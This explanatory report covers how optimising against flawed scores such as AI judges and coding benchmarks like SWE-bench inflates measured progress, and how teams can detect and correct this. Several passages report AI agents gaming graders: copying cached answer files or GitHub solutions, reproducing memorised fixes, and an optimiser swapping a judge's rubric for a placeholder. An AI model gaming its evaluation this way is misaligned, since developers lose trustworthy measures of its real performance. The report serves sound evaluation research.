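# Optimising against a flawed score: how measured progress can outrun real progress, and how a team can prevent it

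## How a score can rise while performance does not

Teams that build AI systems mostly improve them by trial and selection. They change the system, use a grader to score the new version on a set of tasks, and keep the change if the score rises. The score usually stands in for something slower and more expensive to measure, such as whether a customer's problem was solved, and the grader sometimes gets it wrong. Along with real improvements, the team will therefore keep some changes that raise the score only because of the grader's mistakes. Economists and social scientists described versions of this problem in the 1970s, and most people now call it Goodhart's law.

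An invented example, used throughout with the same numbers, shows how a score can rise while performance does not. A company's assistant answers customer-support requests. An AI judge (a language model that grades another system's output) passes or fails the assistant's answers to 400 stored requests, and the score is the percentage that pass. The assistant actually resolves 240 of the requests (60%) and leaves 160 unresolved. The judge passes 90% of the answers that resolve the request (216) and 25% of those that don't (40), so 256 of the 400 answers pass and the score is 64%.

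Over the following months the team tries many changes and keeps those that raise the score, until it reaches 76%. The assistant still resolves 240 requests, and the judge still passes 216 of those answers. But the judge now also passes 55% of the answers to unresolved requests.

| Invented example | Answers | Passes at the start | Passes months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 240 | 216 (90%) | 216 (90%) |
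| Unresolved | 160 | 40 (25%) | 88 (55%) |
| All | 400 | 256 (64%) | 304 (76%) |

All 48 extra passes went to answers that solve nothing. The judge is the same model with the same instructions, and only the answers have changed. A pass is also less reliable. At the start, 84% of passing answers (216 of 256) deserved to pass, but months later only 71% (216 of 304) did.

In symbols, with *r* for the share truly resolved, *t* for the pass rate on resolved answers and *f* for the false-pass rate (the share of truly bad outputs that the grader accepts):

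score = *r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.64 at the start

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.76 months later

The team sees only the score, but the formula has three unknowns. If *f* had stayed at 25%, a score of 76% would have meant that the assistant resolved about 78.5% of requests, about 74 more than before. In fact, the score reached 76% because *f* rose, while the assistant resolved no more requests than before. If *f* rose to 100%, the score would reach 94%, again with no more requests resolved.

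Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, applies the same arithmetic to a real experiment. Zhou had language models answer grade-school maths problems and judge their own answers without a key, then trained them to prefer the answers they had accepted. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94. Accuracy, which Zhou checked against a key that the judge never saw, stayed near 0.20, and the false-pass rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three points, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts and not from the training method. The gap was large partly because Zhou deliberately suppressed the models' reasoning to keep accuracy low, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. With reasoning restored, on a related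 set of problems where the model started at 84% accuracy, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 0.09.

### Objective, score and error

The *true objective* is what the team wants more of, whether or not it is easy to measure. In this example, it is resolved requests. The *proxy score* is the number the team computes and optimises instead, which here is the judge's pass rate. *Measurement error* is the proxy score minus the true value. It is 4 points at the start of the example and 16 points later.

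Those first 4 points make the judge look more accurate than it was. It wrongly failed 24 answers and wrongly passed 40, so 64 of its 400 verdicts were wrong, but most of these errors cancelled out in the total. A small overall error can include many individual mistakes, and selection acts on those individual mistakes.

Error has two parts. *Noise* is the part due to chance, such as which 400 requests happened to go into the store, or a verdict that flips when the judge reads the same answer twice. Grading more requests and repeating the grading both reduce it. *Bias* is systematic error, which remains however often the grading is repeated. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that scored a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its naming conventions, although the program never released its memory and would crash under sustained load. A human expert scored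 it 1. If the support team graded 4,000 requests instead of 400, its 76% would be more precise but still 16 points off.

A score is *miscalibrated* when it does not match the true performance it is taken to show, for example when a system that scores 76% has a true performance of 60%. Calibration depends on both the judge and the answers it scores. If the company had checked its judge at the outset against *trusted labels* (slow or expensive judgements, such as an expert's, that it accepts as close to the truth), it would have found an error of 4 points, and that estimate would have been correct for those answers. Zhou tested this by freezing the original judge and having it score answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, the judge's false-pass rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, while the number of wrong answers barely changed.

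### Why choosing by score also selects for error

The team scores each proposed version of the system, or *candidate*, and then keeps or drops it. A candidate's score is its true value plus an error. Picking the highest score therefore favours candidates with a high true value or a large positive error, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Suppose, still in the invented example, that one candidate fixes 8 of the unresolved requests. Each fix raises that request's chance of passing from 25% to 90%, so the candidate gains about 5 passes. A rival fixes none of the requests, but it words the unresolved answers more confidently, which raises their false-pass rate from 25% to 30%. The rival gains 8 passes and wins. Nobody has lied or broken a rule, and the person who wrote the confident wording may well have thought it was better service. Confident wording is also easier to find than a working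 fix for a billing fault, so over months of trials the team will see more candidates that rely on it.

Scoring error is harmful when it differs between candidates, because selection can then accumulate it. A bias that added the same 4 points to every candidate would not change their ranking, so it would not affect the choice between them.

Wahi saw this effect in production software that rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise the agent's score on reviews of legal documents. The judge of the agent's reasoning favoured certain standard terms. The optimiser was not given this information, but it still produced instructions that made the agent open every explanation with a block of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Wahi's field report uses small test suites of 9 to 100 cases and single-run figures,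 so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by one case at most, which is too little to explain the rise.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The economist Charles Goodhart encountered this problem at the Bank of England. Around 1970, the Bank's research found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, and the Bank cited it as one argument for lifting direct controls on credit. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship broke down within a couple of years for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, but held for a narrower measure. He attributes much of the breakdown to the new policy itself, which led banks to compete for deposits. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the relationship almost always broke down worst for the measure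 the central bank had chosen.

At a 1975 conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), reposted on a central-banking blog, he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim at about the same time, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". An indicator can therefore harm what it measures as well as misreport it. Where officials rated police by the share of crimes solved (the clearance rate), a burglar caught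 in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other, unsolved burglaries, some of which, on the evidence Campbell cites, the burglar probably had not committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate but made justice worse. Campbell admitted that most of the evidence was anecdotal.

The version of Goodhart's law that people usually quote comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong, because many targets remain useful measures for a while. It also doesn't explain how or when a measure fails.

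### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, supply that account by separating four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart is a statistical effect. If the score is the goal plus random error, a candidate with a very high score probably has both a good true value and a lucky error. Suppose the support team scores thirty versions of the assistant that all resolve 60% of requests. Their scores will vary by chance around 64%, and the top one will look like progress. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this affects every inexact measure. It is the mildest variant, because a higher score still points to a higher true value, though the real gain is smaller than it appears. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to choosing basketball players by height alone. They think it is the easiest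 variant to correct, because a team can estimate how much luck to expect and lower the winner's score to match. This report covers that calculation later.

With *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves the system into conditions where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Say the company tested its judge on answers of two or three paragraphs, and among those the more thorough ones did resolve more requests. After months of selection, the assistant writes ten paragraphs that cover every contingency and make the one step the customer needs hard to find. The original test included no answers like that. Discounting the score for luck will not help here, and Demski and Garrabrant consider this failure harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp. An extreme case occurred in Wahi's early prototype, where an optimiser was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings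 of code closer to human ratings. The optimiser replaced the whole grading guide with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies and silently filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. A flat 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the working judge's ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimiser chose the broken version.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on a feature that accompanies success without producing it. In the support log, resolved answers often end with a confirmation, such as a note that a refund is on its way, because the assistant has issued the refund. The team notices this and instructs the assistant to end every answer with a confirmation. The judge then passes more answers, but the assistant issues no more refunds than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman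 and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. A reward model is trained on preference comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. The stock terms in Wahi's legal reviews are another example.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. If the company pays an outside contractor for each point of score, the contractor has a reason to study what the judge accepts and write answers to suit. Campbell reports a case of this in Texarkana, where contractors teaching struggling pupils earned money based on gains on a test, and taught them answers to items on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton left this variant out of their results because their models were too weak to manipulate a grader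 on purpose, but warned that stronger ones might. By 2026, Wahi's agents were opening cached answer files and copying from them.

The remedy depends on which mechanism is at work. A larger set of requests would reduce how many of the thirty versions score well by luck, but it would not address the confirmations.

### Rising less, stalling, falling

A score can rise with quite different outcomes for the true objective. To the nearest point, the support assistant would score 76% if it now resolved 66% of requests with a false-pass rate of 49%, if it resolved 60% with a rate of 55%, as in the example, or if it had fallen to 54% with a rate of about 60%.

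Each outcome has occurred in practice. The true objective *rose less* than the score when Wahi tuned a judge's instructions on 15 folders of code until its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 80% of the time. Over all 54 folders, the same instructions matched 51.9% of the time, up from 46.3% at the start. Even the 51.9% is slightly uncertain, because most of the reference ratings came from another model calibrated to human ones. The true objective *stalled* with Zhou's maths models and Wahi's stock terms.

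In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) reports a case where performance fell although the only optimisation was keeping the highest-scoring solutions. A model wrote eight solutions at a time to a small programming task, and the two that an evaluator scored highest seeded the next batch, for twelve rounds. Half of the score came from tests and half from an AI judge. On a task about merging overlapping ranges of numbers, the evaluator's average score ended near 0.97 while correctness on hidden tests fell to 0.667. The winning program also merged ranges that do not touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a strength. The hidden suite had only three checks for this task, so the fall amounts to one failed check, but it happened in both runs. On two of the other three tasks, no gap appeared because the model solved them from the start, and on the last,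 a gap opened but closed by the final round. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, reports these null results in full.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the metric as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy. They model optimisation by looking only at cases where *M* exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold without limit. In the "benign" case, the correlation between metric and goal approaches zero among the cases above the threshold, but the expected goal still rises towards its maximum, so a fading correlation does not by itself prove harm. In the "weak" case, the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, however high the metric goes. In the "strong" case, it falls to its minimum. The three cases correspond roughly to performance rising less than the score, stalling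 and falling.

The outcome depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, the highest scores go with lower values of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi add that the relationship between error and goal also matters. In their strong case, the biggest errors occur where the goal is lowest.

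A pass/fail judge creates a link of that kind because it can wrongly pass only bad answers. The support score cannot exceed 100%, so results about unlimited thresholds do not apply exactly. But an assistant that resolves 54% of requests has 184 unresolved answers that the judge could wrongly pass, while one that resolves 66% has 136, so the weaker assistant's score can be inflated more.

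## Choosing a score and finding out what it misses

Before optimising anything, a team can find many of a score's weaknesses by writing down the true objective, listing what the score leaves out, and predicting how a candidate could raise the score without serving the objective.

In the invented support example, "resolved" needs a definition that someone could check against a real case. The company might count a case as resolved if the customer got what they were entitled to and did not have to write again about the same problem within a week. The AI judge reads only the request and the answer, so it can check very little of that.

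| Part of the objective (invented example) | What the judge has to go on | How a candidate could pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| The refund or repair really happened | The answer's own account of it | Announce refunds that nobody issued |
| The customer got only what was due | No order record and no refund policy | Grant whatever the customer asks for |
| The customer did not have to write again | Nothing after the first answer | Sound final and leave out the awkward step |
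| New kinds of request get resolved too | 400 stored requests, all of them old | Handle the stored kinds well and neglect the rest |

The last column holds predictions, and the company can test some of them straight away. For example, someone can write twenty answers that announce imaginary refunds, run the judge on them and count how many pass. If most do, any candidate that writes this way will score higher for it. No such list will be complete, though, and few people would have predicted that Wahi's optimiser would replace a judge's grading guide with a placeholder.

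### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, because they test for things, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. They ask whether a test has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures what its makers say it does. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare language models. A benchmark's makers choose a task to represent an abstract phenomenon, score the task with a metric, and use the score to support a claim about the phenomenon. In a well-known set of grade-school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A model could fail by misreading a question, so the score may partly reflect reading comprehension.

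Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. A team of 29 experts read the rest and kept 445, each presenting a benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

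The figures are somewhat rough, because one reviewer coded most of the articles, and when two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed only moderately. But it would take a lot of miscoding to turn 16% into a majority.

The review ends with eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon, measure it and nothing else, choose representative tasks, admit the limits of any reused data, prepare for models having seen the answers, use statistics when comparing models, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. A team building a private score can use most of this unchanged. To show why tasks should be representative, Bean and colleagues describe a maths exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's results on it would not predict how the model copes with larger ones. The company's 400 stored requests could have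 a similar flaw if, for example, staff had kept the tidy ones.

A developer can also check validity with data. Two tests of the same thing should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different things should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, while benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability. The accuracy score on BBQ, which developers report as a measure of social bias, agreed more closely with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias measure in recent commercial releases, so a developer who raised that score might mostly have improved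 the model's reasoning. Weak agreement means that the label is a poor guide to what a team would be optimising, though it does not prove that a benchmark is invalid, since two benchmarks may define "bias" in different but defensible ways.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a flawed score comes from programming. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real issue (a bug report or change request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and the grader runs tests the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the original human fix and should pass with the model's patch. The others check that the patch broke nothing else.

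Many of the early tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers to a task, and kept 500. For the next year and a half, AI companies quoted scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, in their launch announcements. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark.

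OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the 138 were flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not share. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task never mentioned. One task describes a single bug in a maths function, but its tests cover three. The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

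These percentages don't represent the whole set, because OpenAI picked the tasks that a strong model kept failing. They do give a minimum of 82 tasks (59.4% of 138), or 16% of the 500, before anyone checks the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If nobody could solve those 82 tasks fairly, a model could not fairly score above 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

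OpenAI also found that models had trained on the answers. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter, `edit_only`, that did not appear in the issue, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to draw out what they had memorised. Each reproduced the original human fix or exact task wording for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

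### Two errors in opposite directions

A faulty test lowers the score by failing a correct patch, while a leaked solution raises it by letting a model pass without the skill the task is meant to require. These errors partly cancel out in the total, as the support judge's mistakes did.

SWE-bench Verified's net error might have been near zero, but that would not have made it any better for choosing between models. A test that requires an unstated name fails nearly every model that has to work from the issue alone, so by itself it lowers their scores about equally. Leaks favour whichever model remembers more. A model that has seen the fix also knows the unstated name, so it can pass tests that other models fail. Once the leading models had solved most of the sound tasks, remembering fixes was one of the few ways left to gain points. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected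 exposure to the benchmark during training.

OpenAI did not estimate how much the score was inflated. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, come closer by disguising the tasks. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote nearby code without changing its behaviour. The pass rates of four models on SWE-bench Verified then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguises did not lower the pass rate on tasks newer than the models, so they had not simply made the work harder. The drop measures how much the models relied on familiar names and layouts, which is broader than remembering a particular fix. In a separate test, experts revealed each issue piece by piece and watched for details the models could not have known. Every model showed signs of a leak on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled the patch or the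 tests themselves on more than 18%.

Downward errors, where tests reject valid work, are easier to prove. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. The audit has a rule worth copying, which is that no error may be declared on judgement alone. To show that a test is too strict, an auditing agent must write a patch that follows the instructions and run it to confirm that the test rejects it. To show that an accepted patch is wrong, the agent must produce a case where the patch fails. On 1,091 of the tasks (48%), at least one of the two AI systems doing the audit concluded that the tests reject valid work.

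### The replacements

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that roughly 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. That estimate falls between the 200 broken tasks counted in a review by AI agents under human supervision and the 249 counted by human engineers. This time some of the faulty tests could inflate scores, because they checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding models that copied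 solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

In October 2026 Scale AI published a repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). It repaired or removed 480 of the 731 original tasks, leaving 642. Most of the defects made correct work fail. In 403 of the 480 tasks, the main fault was unstated requirements, contradictory instructions or a broken grading setup, while in 56 it was leaked solutions or weak tests. When engineers changed an instruction in response to the audit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team also cut the agents' access to the internet. Earlier, one leading model had passed 351 tasks on which it copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub. With GitHub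 blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the best system, solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks. The benchmark can still separate weaker systems, and scores on a hard subset of 51 tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but it can no longer rank the leaders. Its makers also can't rule out that models are reproducing fixes they learned in training, since the projects and their fixes are older than the models, and blocking internet access only stops models from looking up answers.

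By late 2026 the field had not settled on a successor. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) observes that companies now also advertise scores on internal benchmarks that nobody outside can check, and proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with the results of manual review, the requirements hidden in the tests, the checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. A team could require the same information for the scores on its own dashboard.

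### What the tests never covered

Even if every test were fair and no solution had leaked, the score would still leave something out, because a project's maintainers (the people who decide which changes go in) want more from a patch than passing tests. To measure how much more, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in real life (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

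Maintainers are inconsistent judges, so METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval scores 50%. After this correction, the approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the issue.

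METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after a review, and that better prompting might remove many of the problems. The newest model tested dated from late 2025. The gap seemed to widen over time, but that trend disappears when METR includes only the models that were the best available at their release.

In the study, METR had maintainers check patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only 1 of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI looked among the tasks most likely to be faulty, and with only 27 issues the true rate could be almost one in five. A maintainer may also object to an unfairly failed patch because of other problems in it.

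### When a proxy is still worth using

A team might wonder whether to optimise a proxy at all. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that replacing a complex value with a simple metric distorts what people care about, and calls this *value capture*. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that proxies by definition distort values, but they also let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated or expensive to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

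Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a world with several features that people care about and limited resources to spend on them. The true objective depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some. If someone maximises the proxy completely, every feature it omits ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, if an omitted feature were still above its minimum, lowering it would free resources to spend on a measured feature. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

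Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, the true value is the sum of happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can be below zero, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best outcome is *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32, worth 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and someone maximises happiness alone, the result is *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, worth 4.25. This is a clear loss for a world that began at (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain for one that began at (2, 2), worth 4.

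Neth draws two conditions from this. If the best achievable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, maximising the proxy cannot reach it. If today's state keeps an omitted feature above its minimum, and every state without that feature is worse than today's, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. Neth finds both conditions plausible in practice. The same reasoning also shows when a proxy is worth using. In the example, maximising the proxy falls short of the ideal by 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.4, so measuring and maximising the true objective is worthwhile only if the resources this takes are worth less than that.

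These results concern the long run and do not show how soon the decline begins. They also assume that optimisation continues until the score can rise only if something else gets worse. Real systems can often still improve on everything at once. METR found that the step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, which the SWE-bench tests do not measure. Neth suggests revising the proxy as it fails, using several proxies, or stopping once things get worse. Each of these requires someone to notice what the proxy does not record.

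### One score, several scores, or a score with constraints

A single score makes selection easy because the team can pick the higher number, but anything the score omits can get worse unnoticed. Adding scores measures more of the objective. For example, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* combines tests of whether code works with several measures of its quality, based on the practices of the project it belongs to. This addresses some of the complaints from METR's maintainers.

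Adding more scores helps less than a team might expect. As Neth points out, a set of proxies can still miss a feature that nobody can measure. Desai and colleagues' results also suggest that two scores with different names may measure much the same thing. The team also has to decide what to do when the scores disagree. If it averages them, it has a single score again, and a candidate can make up for a loss on one part with a gain on another.

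A team can prevent that exchange by adding a constraint. It still maximises one number, but rejects any candidate that fails a separate requirement, however high its score. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is a coding benchmark built this way. Practising engineers wrote its 100 tasks, 76 of which stay private to limit leaks. Weighted criteria give partial credit, while "must-pass blockers" represent faults that would make a maintainer refuse the patch. Before release, the untouched code had to score 0 and the reference solution 1.0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with deliberately lazy or cheating patches that the grader must classify correctly, which is the same kind of test as the twenty imaginary refunds. The two best models score 67.3% and 63.7%, on tasks that Pigott selected to be difficult for them.

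The support company could keep trying to raise the judge's pass rate, but reject any candidate that announces a refund missing from the payment records. That check needs no AI judge, and it would reject the candidate that confirms refunds without issuing them. It would not catch long answers that bury the one useful step.

A constraint can also be easier to use than another score, because the team only needs to know whether a candidate meets a minimum. An extension of Neth's example shows how much this might help. Suppose that nobody can measure beauty precisely, but people can tell whether it has fallen below 3. Maximising happiness under that constraint gives happiness *x* ≈ 3.58 and beauty *y* = 3, for a value of 6.58, almost the best possible 6.64. But the minimum has to be high enough. If it is 1 instead of 3, the same process ends at a value of about 5.17, which is worse than leaving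 a world that started at (3, 3) unchanged.

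## Measuring the score's error against trusted labels

A team that has listed a score's likely weaknesses still has to measure how large the score's error is. To do this, the team has experts judge a sample of the outputs that the grader has already judged, and compares the two sets of verdicts. In the invented support example, the company could learn this way that its judge's false-pass rate has risen from 25% to 55%.

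### Drawing and labelling the sample

The company starts by picking, say, 200 of the assistant's current answers at random. If someone picked them by hand, or took only the answers that customers complained about, the result would apply only to those answers, not to the assistant's answers in general.

A team can still use what it knows about the outputs by sorting them into groups, sampling at random within each group, and weighting the results by group size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated this on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence. With 200 labels allocated in proportion to group size, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 2.8 or so that a plain random sample would have given. When every group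 got the same number of labels, the error rose to 4.6 points because too few labels went to the large groups. The model's stated confidence was often far too high, but this did no harm because it was used only to sort the answers.

The experts should label each answer without knowing whether the judge passed it or which version of the assistant wrote it. An expert who sees the verdict may lean towards agreeing with it, and one who knows that an answer comes from the new version may want it to be better. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the three authors rated 150 model responses for harmfulness without seeing the model, the stage of training or the judge's score. They compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two, then did the same for the judge. The people scored 0.81 and the judge 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect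 agreement and 0 is chance. The judge seemed to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than the authors did, so they trusted its scores to show changes during training but not absolute levels of harmfulness.

In the support example, 200 labels would typically produce this table:

| Invented example, current answers | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say resolved | 108 | 12 | 120 |
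| Experts say unresolved | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| All | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The judge's *hit rate*, the share of truly good outputs that it accepts, is 108 of 120, or 90%. Its false-pass rate is 44 of 80, or 55%.

### Correcting the score

With these two rates, the company can work backwards from the score to the true rate, starting from the earlier formula for the score:

score = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

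Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

score − false-pass rate = true rate × (hit rate − false-pass rate)

and therefore

true rate = (score − false-pass rate) / (hit rate − false-pass rate)

An assistant that resolved nothing would still score 55% with this judge, and one that resolved everything would score 90%. The current score of 76% is 21 points above the bottom of that 35-point range, which implies a true resolution rate of 21/35, or 60%.

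Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to use the results of an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a condition is, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Measuring the judge's overall error once and subtracting it from later scores does not work, because the overall error depends on the true rate even when the judge itself does not change. At the start of the example, the judge overstated a true rate of 60% by 4 points. With the same hit and false-pass rates, it would have scored an assistant that resolves 80% of requests at 77%, which is 3 points too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of about 71%, so the score is too high below that rate and too low above it.

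The formula needs a hit rate above the false-pass rate, and preferably far above it. If the rates are equal, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often and the formula divides by zero. If the rates are close, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies any error in the score or in the two rates.

The correction also assumes that error rates measured on the labelled sample hold for the data being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly judged 3 of the other 94 to be similar. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. But none of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the same error rates applied to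 such pairs, which they call "plausible but untested".

### When the calibration is out of date

Optimisation makes that assumption especially risky. Suppose the company had measured its judge carefully before the months of trials, found a hit rate of 90% and a false-pass rate of 25%, and kept using them. It would now compute

(0.76 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) ≈ 0.785

and report that the assistant resolves about 78.5% of requests. The raw score was 16 points too high and the corrected one is 18.5 points too high. The correction has enlarged the illusion, because dividing by 0.65 turns a false gain of 12 points into one of 18.5. It also makes the number look more trustworthy, since the company can truthfully say that it checked its judge against experts.

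The same thing would have happened with Zhou's maths models. Before training, the judge had a hit rate of about 96% and a false-pass rate of 65%, and the formula correctly converted its pass rate of 72% into an accuracy of about 21%. After training, the pass rate was 94%, and the formula with the old rates would have given an accuracy of 92%, when the true figure was 20%. Measuring the rates again would have exposed the problem, but the judge would still have been of little use, because its hit rate and false-pass rate then differed by only 6 points. With so small a gap, an error of one point in the pass rate would have changed the corrected accuracy by about 17 points.

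Fresh labels settle the matter without any formula. If experts label 200 current support answers and find 120 resolved, the estimate is 60%, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.07

So the company can be fairly sure that the true rate lies between 53% and 67%, which rules out both 76% and 78.5%. (If it cares only about its 400 stored requests, the margin shrinks to about 5 points, because the experts have judged half of them.) Even 50 labels, with a margin of 14 points, would have cast doubt on 78.5%. Small gains are much harder to confirm, because comparing two versions with 200 labels each leaves a margin of nearly 10 points on the difference. Halving a margin takes four times as many labels.

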